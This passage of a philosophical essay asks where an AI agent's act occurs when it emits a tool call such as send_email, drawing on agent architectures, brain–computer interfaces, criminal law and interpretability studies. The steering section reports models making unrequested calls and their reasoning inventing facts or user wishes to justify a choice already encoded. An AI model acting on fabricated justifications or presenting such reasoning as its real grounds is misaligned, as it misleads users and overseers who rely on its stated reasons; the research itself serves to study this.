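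### Actions on memory and actions on the world

Whether the harness is a limb also depends on where the agent's environment begins. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes drawing that line between external and internal actions. External actions, also called grounding, affect something outside the agent, such as a website, a robot or a person. Internal actions work on the agent's own memory. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, learning writes to it, and reasoning uses the model to update the short-term working memory.

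Suppose that the agent, after emailing the caterer, saves a note that he needs three days' notice. The note may be a tool call in the same format as send_email, and the harness may parse and run it the same way. But on this scheme saving the note is a learning action, and nothing outside the agent needs to change. When a simple agent reasons, the model's text joins the context and no function runs. So where an act occurs may depend on what kind of act it is. A passage of reasoning can be complete once the model emits it, but saving a note also requires execution, and an email has to leave the agent.

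Sumers and colleagues suggest two criteria for the boundary between an agent and its environment, controllability and coupling. By the first, Wikipedia is external because other people can change it without warning, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit could be part of its memory. Running code in the agent's own virtual environment counts as internal reasoning, while running it on an outside machine counts as an external action. By the second, they would rather treat parts that engineers designed for each other and that depend on each other as components of one agent.

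By these criteria, the parser in Maria's harness is inside the agent, because it and the prompt's description of the call format are of little use without each other. The paper also treats the code that carries out an agent's external actions as part of its procedural memory, its knowledge of how to do things. A send_email function written for this agent would therefore be something like a practised movement. The mail server is outside, since the agent doesn't control it and the theatre's ticketing software may use it too. With the line drawn there, the email leaves the agent at 10:04:06, which supports the execution view. But Sumers and colleagues let people choose whichever framing is useful, provided they keep to it. Their criteria help engineers describe a system consistently, and a defender of the emission view could just as consistently draw the line around the model.

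### The instrument answer

On the instrument answer, the agent uses code as a person uses a lever. Someone who lifts a stone with a lever has lifted it herself, even though only the lever touches the stone. The lever need not be part of her, and she can swap it for another. This fits how developers treat tools, since they write send_email once, connect it to whichever model they like, and replace it without retraining the model. The instrument answer also avoids a difficulty for the limb answer, because an instrument doesn't have to send back detailed signals or have grown up with its user.

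The strongest reply to the instrument answer is that a person needs hands to use a lever. If all the code is an instrument, the model needs some other means of using it, and only producing tokens is left. The instrument answer then depends on the emission view, which takes producing tokens to be the agent's basic action.

The harness also seems to use the model as much as the model uses the harness. It starts the model, selects what goes into its context and stops it when it reaches a limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares it to a horse's harness, which people use to guide the animal's power. On this comparison, the harness is Maria's instrument for directing the model. The model could still use it too, just as an alarm clock that wakes a carpenter every morning is one of her instruments. But the comparison suggests that the instrument answer fits send_email better than it fits the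 code that runs the loop.

Philosophers who hold the extended mind thesis think that some instruments become parts of their users. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whose argument Trott recounts, imagine Otto, who has a very poor memory and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as other people would recall it from memory. They conclude that the notebook is part of his mind. A harness that stores the model's notes does much the same job as Otto's notebook. The send_email tool changes the world and does not hold information for the model, so the argument about Otto does not make it part of the agent.

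Trott is also wary of where such reasoning might end, and asks whether all of Python is part of the system if a model can run it. He thinks it is more useful to ask which components produced a particular behaviour. For the email, those components would include the model, the harness, the mail servers and arguably Maria. Together they may be the right unit for explaining how the message arrived, but they are too wide a system to be the agent that sent it, since they include the person who could have refused.

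The instrument answer leaves open when the act ends. A lever lifts its load while the agent pushes, but the harness sends the email after the model has emitted the call. Himmelreich says that in an extended action the tool moves "in the course of" the agent's performing it, which suggests that the model is still emailing when the harness sends the message at 10:04:06. In his example, a pilot can set a drone to fly a patrol pattern, and its movements may be her actions while she does nothing. But a pilot can normally call the drone back, so the comparison would be closer if the harness let the model cancel a message.

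### The addressee answer

On the addressee answer, the tool call is a request, which another party can grant or refuse. Like a request, a call specifies what should happen and leaves someone or something else to do it. The answer also explains the refused run simply. The agent's act was complete once it had asked, so Maria's refusal didn't interrupt it. Developers often call tool calls requests, but as their manuals showed, their wording is poor evidence.

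In J. L. Austin and John Searle's theory of speech acts, a speaker makes a request only if she is trying to get the hearer to do something the hearer is able to do. Austin also required the hearer to understand what the words mean and what they are for, which he called uptake. If a customer says "Water, please" in a language that nobody in the room understands, she has at most tried to ask. If the waiter understands her and brings nothing, she has still asked, because a request doesn't have to be granted to count as one.

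If the agent is asking the harness to do something, parsing looks like uptake, the hearer's recognition of what is being asked, because it determines which function the string is meant to run and with what arguments. The agent would then have asked for nothing until the harness read the string at 10:00:05, which would support the view that the agent's act occurs at parsing. It would not support the view that the act occurs at execution, because carrying out a request is the hearer's act.

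The addressee answer faces a difficulty, because a request gives the hearer a reason to weigh against others, and deterministic code does not weigh reasons. It runs the function if the string fits the pattern. A format check that stops a call with no recipient is no more refusing a request than a lock that stays shut when the key doesn't fit. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe that we rely on machines but do not trust them, whereas asking someone for something usually involves a little trust, since she might agree and then not do it. If we defined a request more loosely, as any input that another system may or may not act on, pressing a light switch would also be a request, and the addressee answer would no longer differ from the instrument answer.

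Code can, however, carry a person's answer. If Maria writes a rule that the harness may accept quotes below a certain price without asking her and must reject the rest, she has in effect answered each request in advance. The code then acts as what Joel Feinberg, cited by Himmelreich, describes as a mere "mouthpiece", a proxy who is a tool in the way that a telephone is. Not every barrier works this way. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes permissions, which determine what an agent may do without asking, from sandboxing, which limits what its code can do at all. A call that hits a sandbox limit is more like a person walking into a wall than like someone who has asked and been told no.

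Maria is a much better addressee than the code because she understands the draft and can refuse it over the price. But the model may not be asking her anything. If the harness adds the approval step without mentioning it in the context, the model has no information that anyone will read the call, so it can't be trying to get her to do something. The combined system may still ask her, since it shows her the draft and a button. The same tokens could therefore be part of a request in one harness and not in another.

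It also matters whether Maria gives permission or does the task herself. If she presses the button and the harness sends the message, she has given permission, and the sending can still be the agent's act, just as a teenager who borrows her father's car with his permission does the driving herself. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* also describes agents with a person in the loop who may carry out the task. If the agent asked Maria to send the draft from her own account and she did, she would have emailed the caterer, and the agent would only have asked her to.

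Suppose a second model reviews each draft in Maria's place. Unlike a format check, it can respond to the content of a message, and the first model could give it reasons for accepting a high price. Anyone who credits the first model with beliefs and intentions has little reason to deny them to the second. But the two models may form a single agent. Sumers and colleagues ask whether a system with one prompt for proposing and another for evaluating contains one agent or two. By their coupling criterion, a reviewer that exists only to check this agent's drafts is a component of it. Its review would then be part of the agent's own deliberation, and the first model's call would be a proposal that the agent had not yet adopted. A reviewer that checks calls for hundreds of unrelated agents looks more like a separate party, whose approval resembles Maria's.

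A call comes closest to an ordinary request when a second model does the work. According to *SkVM*, some harnesses can start sub-agents that work alongside the main one. Maria's agent might start one and tell it to accept the caterer's quote politely. The sub-agent would choose the wording and write its own call to send_email. On the emission view, the sub-agent emailed the caterer and the first model got it to do so. In Himmelreich's terms, the first model could still be an agent of the emailing, as a president is when a spokesperson delivers her statement. For a proxy action, Ludwig also requires that the principal authorise the proxy. The first model's call might count as authorisation, but any authority the model has to accept quotes comes from Maria, who may not have allowed it to pass that authority on.

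## Brain–computer interfaces as a human comparison

People who use brain–computer interfaces act through software that has to interpret them before anything happens. The interface records activity in a person's brain and turns it into commands for a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm, so a paralysed person can operate the device without moving. Whether AI agents have intentions is disputed, but the users of these interfaces clearly do. Their case therefore shows how hard it is to locate an act when a program stands between the agent and the effect, even if the agent's intentions are not in doubt.

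Suppose that Maria's bookkeeper, Pavel, is paralysed and accepts the caterer's quote himself. The message is on his screen, and he clicks Send through a brain–computer interface.

### From a brain signal to a click

*Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) describes steps that are much the same in most brain–computer interfaces. Electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside its tissue pick up electrical activity. The system amplifies and digitises the signal and extracts the relevant features, which a program called the decoder translates into a command. Many systems also show users the result, so that they can change their brain activity and try again.

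| Stage | Pavel's interface | Maria's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | Pavel intends to click and imagines moving his thumb | The model computes probabilities for the next token |
| Output | Electrodes record his brain activity | The model emits the call |
| Reading | The decoder classifies the recording as a click | The harness parses the call |
| Execution | The mail program sends the message | The harness runs send_email |
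| Feedback | Pavel sees that the message has gone | The harness writes "message accepted" into the context |

Pavel's interface is active, meaning that the user performs a mental task on purpose. Imagining moving the right hand produces a different pattern of brain activity from imagining moving the left hand or a foot, and the decoder links each pattern to a command. One team implanted two chips in a tetraplegic person's brain, in an area where intentions to move form before they reach the motor cortex. The team could then decode a whole goal, such as picking up a bottle, instead of the separate movements.

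In a reactive interface, letters flash on a screen and the user focuses on the one he wants. His brain produces a characteristic signal about 300 milliseconds after that letter flashes, and the system infers his choice from it. A passive interface only monitors states such as workload or arousal and doesn't require the user to do anything.

Designs also differ in how much the user controls after giving a command. With process control, Pavel would steer a wheelchair with commands such as "right, right, right". With goal selection, he would give a single command to drive to the bathroom, and the wheelchair would work out the route. A call to send_email resembles goal selection, because one output starts a procedure that somebody else wrote. An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard is closer to process control.

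### Whether the user acts

Steinert and colleagues argue that Pavel's click counts as an action under the causal theory. He intends to select Send, knows that imagining a thumb movement will select it, and imagines the movement for that reason. The theory identifies actions by their causes, so it doesn't require muscle movement. If a passive interface dimmed the screen when Pavel's attention lapsed, he would not have dimmed it, because no intention of his caused the change.

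They also ask what control a user needs for an event to count as his action. Executory control is the power to start an event by a command, guidance control is the power to alter it as it unfolds, and veto control is the power to stop it. In their view, executory or guidance control can be enough, but veto control alone is not. Engineers are working on interfaces that predict what users want and start a movement without any command. These may be the easiest to use, but they remove the user's executory control.

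By this standard, a bare model has executory control over the email, because the message goes out only if the model emits the call. It has no guidance control after 10:00:05, and it has a veto only if the harness lets it cancel a message. Steinert and colleagues have conscious control in mind, so a model qualifies only if we drop that requirement. If the harness sent every draft after four minutes unless Maria objected, she would have only a veto, and on this account the sending would not be her action.

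The philosopher Tom Buller is more sceptical, arguing in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) that what people do with present interfaces does not meet the conditions for intentional physical action. He argues that the person's intention is not the immediate cause of the movement. He also finds the link between them too unreliable and not responsive enough to what the person intends, and he argues that the intention does not make the right kind of difference to the result. Theories that explain action by willing or trying could count these cases as action if imagining a movement were the same as trying to make it. Buller doubts that it is, given how little present devices can do and how little sensory feedback they provide.

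Buller later added a condition about belief, in a chapter of *Clinical Neurotechnology meets Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Friedrich, Wolkenstein and colleagues. Someone just learning to move a robotic arm has no good reason to believe that thinking about a movement will produce it, so she can hardly intend to move the arm that way. But he does not think an interface has to feel or work like an ordinary arm for its users to act intentionally.

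Maria's agent does well on Buller's conditions for the link between output and effect. With no approval step, send_email runs whenever the model emits a well-formed call, changing the address changes where the message goes, and no email goes out without a call. The doubt about the agent arises earlier in the chain, over whether the model has an intention that the call carries out. Pavel certainly has an intention, and the weak part in his case is the link.

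### Whether practice makes the click a basic action

Steinert and colleagues hold that what users do through an interface is never a basic action, because they do it by performing a mental action first. On this view, reaching for a glass is a basic action for someone who uses her own arm but not for someone who uses a brain-controlled prosthesis.

Drosselmeier and Sellmaier (2021), in *Skilled Action and the Ethics of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reply that this describes beginners. A learner driver has to think about changing gear, while an experienced driver does it during a demanding conversation. They cite a computer game in which players use brain activity recorded from the scalp to steer a ball into a highlighted basket. Players start by trial and error, but after a number of sessions, according to the cited researchers, a player "probably" learns to control the ball without being aware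 of how he does it. Other researchers report that control tends to become automatic with practice and that mental imagery becomes unnecessary. Drosselmeier and Sellmaier conclude that a skilled user moves a prosthetic arm as directly as other people move their own.

Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, adds reports from three users. A tetraplegic woman with 96 microelectrodes in her motor cortex said she controlled a robotic arm "automatically". A patient who had practised extensively with scalp electrodes described the process as seamless. The first person with a Neuralink implant said he simply thought about where he wanted the cursor to go. Yashin points out that all of this evidence is self-reported.

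Three people's descriptions are weak evidence, and such descriptions can be wrong. Steinert and colleagues recount an experiment in which participants came to feel that they controlled a virtual hand, although their brain activity had no effect on it. A player may also move the ball by some mental act without being aware of how he does it. Friedrich and colleagues summarise interviews with users, which suggest that effortless control is not yet typical. Users described the tasks as tedious and exhausting, with one decision after another under time pressure, and healthy users such as gamers and pilots reported discomfort and mental fatigue. So the skill claim is plausible for some practised users but has not been shown to hold for most.

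If the claim is right, a skilled user's basic action is moving the arm, which happens after the decoder. A basic action could then include steps that a machine carries out. This would make it easier to treat sending the email as a basic action of a model together with its harness, as the execution view requires.

The comparison applies less well to the bare model. With practice, Pavel may stop imagining his thumb, because the decoder needs only a pattern of activity it can recognise. No amount of training would let a model leave out the call, because the harness needs the function's name and the caterer's address in writing.

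### The law's bodily movement

Criminal courts need to identify the act because an offence normally requires one. The Model Penal Code, an American template for state laws, defines an act as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary" (UMKC School of Law, *Model Penal Code*). New York also defines an act as "a bodily movement", and counts it as voluntary if the person performs it consciously as a result of effort or determination (New York State Senate, *Culpability; definitions of terms*).

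The act in this sense does not include its results. The textbook section *Voluntary Act* gives the example of someone who places dynamite around a house and activates the detonator. Those are her acts, and the victim's death is a separate element of the crime. *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* attributes a similar view to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds, as Davidson would, that when Jones shoots Smith, Jones's only act is moving her finger. Of the four views about tool calls, the emission view is closest to this because it ends the act at the agent's own output.

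Pavel makes no bodily movement when he clicks, so on a literal reading he does not act. In the University of Sydney's *How brain monitoring tech advances could change the law* (2022), the legal scholar Allan McCay asks which conduct is the criminal act if someone injures another person by controlling a drone by thought alone. *Committing Crimes with BCIs* (2021) considers three candidates, which are the user's neural firings, the user's mental states, and the electronic activity in the interface. Neural firings correspond roughly to emission, and the interface's electronic activity to parsing. Mental states have no counterpart among the four views about tool calls, because none of those views puts the act before the first token.

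Steinert and colleagues think that a literal reading gives an unreasonable result. A criminal court may not punish anyone without a law that covers the case, so a user who deliberately hurt somebody through an interface could escape liability. Judges might stretch "bodily movement" to include a prosthetic arm, although a patient who cannot move would then, in law, have moved her body. They argue that stretching it to a machine elsewhere would go too far, so legislators would have to change the definition. They suggest including "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world".

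They also note that the law would then, for the first time, forbid particular thoughts, namely those that cause harm through a device. The time of the act could shift too if a delay separates the thought from its effect. They consider defining an act as a "willed physical movement" instead, but then the head of a multinational company, asleep in New York, might be acting through machines in factories around the world.

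Drosselmeier and Sellmaier see less need for reform because skilled users don't have to think a special thought to operate the device, so no court would be punishing them for a thought. Following Moore, they also suggest that a change in the brain can count as a bodily movement if it comes about with the intention of affecting the world. The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary on its statute counts movements that result from effort that is "either conscious or habitual", which would suit a practised user, but the movement would still have to be a bodily one. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu favour a broader definition and add that users may deserve different moral treatment where they have limited control over a device or cannot foresee what it will do.

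These proposals are poor evidence about where an act occurs. Steinert and colleagues note that the law uses its concept of action to assign responsibility fairly, and that it leaves thoughts alone partly to protect people from the state. A legislature could have good reasons to define the act as occurring at the body's edge even if philosophers agreed that it occurred elsewhere.

### When the decoder is right by accident

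Davidson's climber lost his grip because his own wish unnerved him. His case shows that a mental state can cause an event without causing it "in the right way", through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. In basic deviance, as in this case, the deviation comes between the mental state and the movement, so it is doubtful that the climber acted at all. If the deviation comes after the movement, as with the man whose stray shot stampeded the pigs, the person clearly acted, and only the result came about by luck.

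Yashin applies this to an interface with two commands, select and delete, whose user moves an image into a folder by looking at it and intending to select it. He assumes the device works so well that its users need no separate mental act. If they did need one, they would already have acted mentally before the decoder did anything, and a decoder error could affect only the result.

In one case, the user accidentally blinks while intending to select the image. The blink distorts the recording, and the decoder recognises the intention only because of the distortion. In another, the decoder misclassifies the signal, but a second software error happens to cancel the mistake. The user gets what he intended both times, but Yashin holds that the chain is deviant in both cases. In his third case, a designer has attached a module to a nearly perfect interface that sometimes swaps the two commands.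 On one occasion the module should swap them but fails to, so the image moves as intended. Yashin thinks this user acted normally, because the module was only an obstacle and this time it did not get in the way.

Several familiar accounts of the "right way" work poorly here. One requires the intention to trigger the chain directly, but in the blink case it does, and the chain still seems deviant. Another requires the intention to guide the movement throughout, but a selection made in a single step leaves nothing to guide. A third requires small changes in the intention to change the result, but a choice between two commands does not allow this. Accounts based on what evolution shaped an intention to do don't apply to a designed device. Yashin prefers to ask whether the route from intention to result reliably produces such results in similar circumstances.

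Something similar could happen to Maria's agent if its harness had no approval step. Suppose the model emits a correct call to send_email, but a bug makes the parser read it as a call to save_draft. An error in the table that links names to functions then makes save_draft run the code for send_email, so the caterer gets the message. If the agent is the bare model, it finished its part before anything went wrong, and luck affected only the result. If the agent is the model with its harness, both errors occurred inside it, before it had affected anything outside. That would be basic deviance, and it would be doubtful that the system had acted at all.

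Yashin's user cannot tell the cancelling errors from the failed swap, and the interface is about equally accurate in both cases. Yashin's verdicts differ only because he counts the faulty software as part of the system the user acts with, and the module as an intruder. He says philosophers need a way to draw this boundary and does not claim to have one. A human body has an obvious edge, but for a harness the boundary depends on whether the code is the agent's limb, its instrument or someone it asks. Judgements about deviance can't settle which it is, because they already assume an answer.

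### How far the comparison goes

The comparison partly holds for learning. Pavel's brain adapts to the decoder, and machine learning can adapt the decoder to him. Developers likewise train models on a calling format until they produce it readily. But a model has normally finished training before it starts work for Maria, and during the task it can adjust only to what is in its context.

Both Pavel and the model also depend on feedback from the device. In one experiment that Steinert and colleagues cite, users felt less in control when researchers delayed the visual feedback. Pavel might therefore feel less like the sender of an email that waited four minutes for approval, but he could still be the one who sent it.

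The comparison is weaker for errors in reading the output. Electrodes deliver a noisy signal, and there is no definite command until the decoder estimates which one the signal most probably corresponds to. In a language model, the sampler selects definite tokens from the probabilities before the harness parses anything. So the decoder occupies the parser's place in the chain but works more like the sampler. This makes the parsing view more attractive for Pavel than for Maria's agent, because the model's output already names a function and an address in a format that developers fixed beforehand.

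Pavel also has a body and a life apart from the device. He wanted to accept the quote before anyone switched the interface on, and if the decoder selected the wrong button, he could say so by speech or with his eyes. Researchers can therefore compare what the decoder did with what he meant. Some locked-in patients can communicate only through an interface, so they are closer to a bare model, but they too had intentions before they had the device. A model's statements about what it meant to do are tokens, like its calls, and the only other direct evidence of what it meant is in its internal activations.

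## Experiments on when a model settles on a call

Researchers can read and change a model's activations while it runs. At 10:00:01, before Maria's agent has emitted anything, the model has already computed activations from her request, and several teams report that they can detect the choice to call a tool in those activations. If they are right, the model may have settled on sending the email before the act occurs on any of the four views.

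### Reading a state and changing it

Let h be the list of a few thousand numbers that make up a model's activations at one layer and one input token. The last input token matters most because the model computes the first token of its reply from the activations there.

To build a probe, researchers record h for many requests, note whether the model went on to call a tool, and fit a weight to each number in h. The probe then computes

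p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of a call. A common score for probes is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a call above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high score means that h contains information about the coming call, but the model may not use that information to produce the call.

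Steering tests whether the model uses it. Researchers average h over the cases in which the model called a tool (μ₊), average it over the cases in which it did not (μ₋), and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The steering vector v points from "no call" towards "call". The researchers then run the model on a new request and replace h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from a call. If calls appear or vanish, the direction v affects the choice. Any large disturbance might upset a model, so a careful experiment also adds a vector of similar length that points somewhere else.

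### Predicting a call before any reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether such a model makes its choice before or after it reasons. They tested two openly available models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from two collections, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Some requests should lead to a tool call and others should not, for example because none of the available tools fits.

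The team trained separate probes for nine positions, starting just before the first reasoning token. At that first position, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.9 in the fourth. The scores fell about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and were close to 1 again by its end. Predictions from before the reasoning matched those from its end in over 80 per cent of cases. Because each position had its own probe, the dip shows only that a simple classifier could read less from the activations at that point, not that the model changed course and changed back.

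The team then steered the models on 100 new requests for each figure below, which come from the strongest push they tried.

| Model and collection | Share of calls that steering suppressed | Share of text replies that steering turned into calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It changed none of the choices.

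In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only function available was set_volume. The probe's estimated probability of a call was 0.16. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play a song and told the user so. With steering towards a call, it began similarly, noting that the request was about music and not volume. It then concluded that the user must want set_volume, since that was the available function, and set the volume to 100.

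Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models sort such changes into categories. The two judges agreed on the category of 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered reasoning invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. The team concludes that written reasoning can justify a choice that the model has already encoded. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports a similar result for final answers rather than tool calls. Before the reasoning began, their probes predicted the answer with a score above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering changed more than half of the answers.

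The team computed the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reply. The changed choices therefore show that this direction influences whether the model makes a call, but not that the state before the reasoning fixes the outcome by itself. Steering also induced more calls in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned (62 per cent on When2Call) than when the team switched reasoning off (29 per cent). The reasoning therefore contributed to the effect, perhaps because a longer reply gives the added vector more steps in which to act.

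### A default of calling, and what suppresses it

Gong and colleagues removed the reasoning and looked only at the first token. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, in which a call begins with its own marker, so the model chooses a call when that marker is the most probable first token. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. The model called a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, and used 300 to look for the mechanism and 200 to test it.

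They first copied activations from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, one layer and one token at a time. Copying had an effect at the verb in earlier layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, copying the state of that last token produced a call on every test prompt. They used the average difference between the two kinds of run at this point as a steering vector. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts raised the share of calls from 0 to 100 per cent, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts did the reverse. In a separate check, even a random vector of the same length at that layer induced calls on 18.7 per cent of the "discuss" prompts.

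The vector came from programming tasks but also worked on others, including one with a tool named send_email. After the researchers adjusted its length, adding it started a call on all 100 test prompts that had previously led to text, and subtracting it stopped all 100 calls. Adding the vector could presumably make an agent like Maria's begin an email to the caterer when she had only asked what it thought of the quote.

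The model's calls were harder to control in longer conversations. In simulated telephone-company support cases from the τ²-Bench benchmark, the model had between 16 and 43 tools and thousands of tokens of earlier conversation. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7 per cent of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it induced calls at 70.0 per cent of the points where the model would have written text. Random vectors stopped 1.5 per cent of calls and induced none. Across the seven models, each with its own vector, the vectors stopped between 36.7 and 97.0 per cent of calls and induced calls at between 7.5 and 92.0 per cent of the points where the models would have written text.

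The most surprising result is that the instructions on how to format a call make calling the default. When the researchers used neutral verbs such as "handle" or "process", the model gave a call an average probability of 0.85, compared with 0.004 for verbs such as "discuss". They then removed parts of the prompt. With only the format instructions left, the probability was close to 1 for both kinds of verb. The tool's description made the probability depend on the request. The default applies only when the user sets something like a task, because empty messages and unrelated questions led to no calls.

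To find out what overrides the default, Gong and colleagues broke down part of the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features, which are components that each respond to some pattern in the input. Features that were more active on "discuss" prompts accounted for nearly twice as much of the difference as features that were more active on "write" prompts, and they mostly made a call less likely. When the researchers switched off the five strongest of these, the model called the tool on 25.5 per cent of the "discuss" prompts. So "discuss" suppresses a call that the model would otherwise make, while "write" largely leaves the default unchanged.

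If this holds for Maria's agent, there may be nothing in the model that corresponds to a positive decision to email the caterer. The call would go ahead because her request to accept the quote didn't trigger whatever normally holds a call back. Unlike a reflex, the outcome would still depend on what she asked for, but it would look more like a habit that can be stopped than a choice between two options.

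### Which tool, and with what arguments

The studies described so far concern whether a model calls a tool at all, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool it calls. They averaged activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests for each tool, and used the difference between two tools' averages as the steering vector. Their prompts included the start of the model's reply, up to the place where the tool's name goes, so whether to make a call was already settled.

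With 15 invented tools, steering made the eight larger models (4 to 27 billion parameters) write the intended tool's name in 56 to 78 per cent of 210 combinations. Without steering, they wrote it in at most 1 per cent, and steering with random vectors of the same length switched the call in at most three of the 210. The 56 to 78 per cent range comes from the revised version of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, which counts a switch only if the model writes the full name. The conference abstract gives 77 to 100 per cent. With real interfaces from the ToolBench collection, the rate was 23 to 37 per cent. Steering never switched a call between send_email and send_message, whose averages are nearly parallel.

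After a switch, the arguments often changed too. When the team steered the model from a weather tool to a search tool on the request "What is the weather in Tokyo?", the argument changed from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". When they steered it towards a share-price tool on a request to set an alarm for 7am, it supplied Apple's ticker symbol, although nobody had mentioned Apple.

A control counts against the idea that the vector carries a plan for the whole call. Wu and colleagues also wrote the new tool's name into the reply without steering. On Gemma 3 4B, the arguments then fitted the new tool's format in 70 per cent of 30 cases, the same rate as with steering. They infer that the arguments can adapt to the name alone, and their attempts to steer the value of an argument failed. In Maria's case, this suggests that the address and the wording depend partly on a function name that the model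 has already emitted. The model might still represent the caterer's address earlier, particularly if it is in her request, but these results do not show that it does.

As a check, Wu and colleagues also gave the user's request alone to a sentence encoder, a separate program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Its output identified the right tool about as well as the model's own activations did. On a harder set of similar tools, it did better than the activations of two of the three models. So a probe that finds "send_email" in a model's activations may only be detecting what the request is about.

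### Needing a tool and calling one

Two papers from May 2026 distinguish between a model having the information that a tool is needed and choosing to call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without one. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, using 900 tasks, and tested it on 2,250 others. Across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe predicted whether a tool was necessary with scores between 0.89 and 0.96.

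The models often called tools regardless of need. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, which fits the default that Gong and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues reduced the waste by starting the model's reply with a sentence chosen according to the probe, such as a statement that the model could solve the task directly. The number of calls fell by 38 per cent, and accuracy by 1.7 per cent. Asking the models to reason about need worked less well, and two Llama models then rarely made a valid call. A single sentence at the start of a reply could prevent a call, so the choice could still be changed after the model had read the whole prompt.

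In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if it got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without the tool. They then gave the models access to a calculator or a search tool. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions.

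The researchers trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the call, then compared the directions of their weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the late layers at the last prompt token, where the model computes its next token, the similarity was close to 0. When they repeated the analysis with a 70-billion-parameter model, they found similarities of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Steering two of the models along the call direction corrected between 66 and 100 per cent of their mistaken choices. The researchers could not run the same test on the need direction, because no output directly shows what a model "believes" about its need, and they acknowledge that this part of their evidence is correlational.

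They call the mismatch a gap between knowing and doing, which may credit the models with too much knowledge. A long multiplication looks hard on the page, and a model's activations could reflect this even if the model doesn't treat the difficulty as a reason to use a calculator. Cheng and colleagues note that the need for a tool was easier to read from activations in arithmetic, where a problem's length hints at its difficulty, than in factual questions. On either interpretation, information can be readable in a model's activations but have little influence on what the model does next.

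### Predictable, settled and irrevocable

A call is predictable if someone with the right information could forecast it better than chance, settled if nothing the agent goes on to do would ordinarily change it, and irrevocable if the agent can no longer prevent it. A high probe score shows only that a call is predictable.

A call can be predictable before the agent has decided to make it. Anyone who read Maria's request could have predicted an email to the caterer before the model had computed anything, much as the sentence encoder predicted which tool a request needed.

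A useful test of when a model settles on a call has to vary the steps between the prompt and the call. A determined outcome isn't enough, because if the sampler always takes the most probable token, the prompt alone determines the whole reply, and the call would count as settled before the model started. For a reasoning model, researchers could generate many chains of reasoning from one prompt and count how often the choice to call changed. The agreement of over 80 per cent that Esakkiraja and colleagues found is an indirect substitute for this test. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the outcome, or the probe may have been wrong.

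The evidence is clearest for a model that doesn't reason and opens a call with its first token. Such a model settles whether to call when the sampler draws that token, or slightly earlier if the token's probability is close to 1. The layer-24 result suggests that most of this decision forms while the model computes a single token. The model then settles the function, followed by the address and the wording, and each stays open until the model emits the tokens that fix it.

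The call becomes irrevocable later, at 10:00:05 for a bare model and at 10:04:06 for a model with a harness that can cancel the message. Until the call is complete, even a bare model can spoil it, for example by leaving out the address. Steering has no bearing on when the call becomes irrevocable, because the experimenters' ability to change the outcome doesn't give the model any ability to back out.

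An intention, unlike a desire, settles what one will do. In the model without reasoning, the state at the end of the prompt comes close to settling the bare choice between calling a tool and replying. Pushing that state can switch the outcome either way, while an equally large push in a random direction mostly does not. In the reasoning models, I think the early, decodable tendency is better called an inclination than a decision, because it makes one outcome likely but the model has yet to write hundreds of tokens that can affect the result.

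### Libet's experiments and their critics

A similar dispute about people goes back to the early 1980s, when the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot moving round a clock face and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, the readiness potential, which began about half a second before the movement. The volunteers reported feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to perform it, though he thought the person still had time to consciously veto it.

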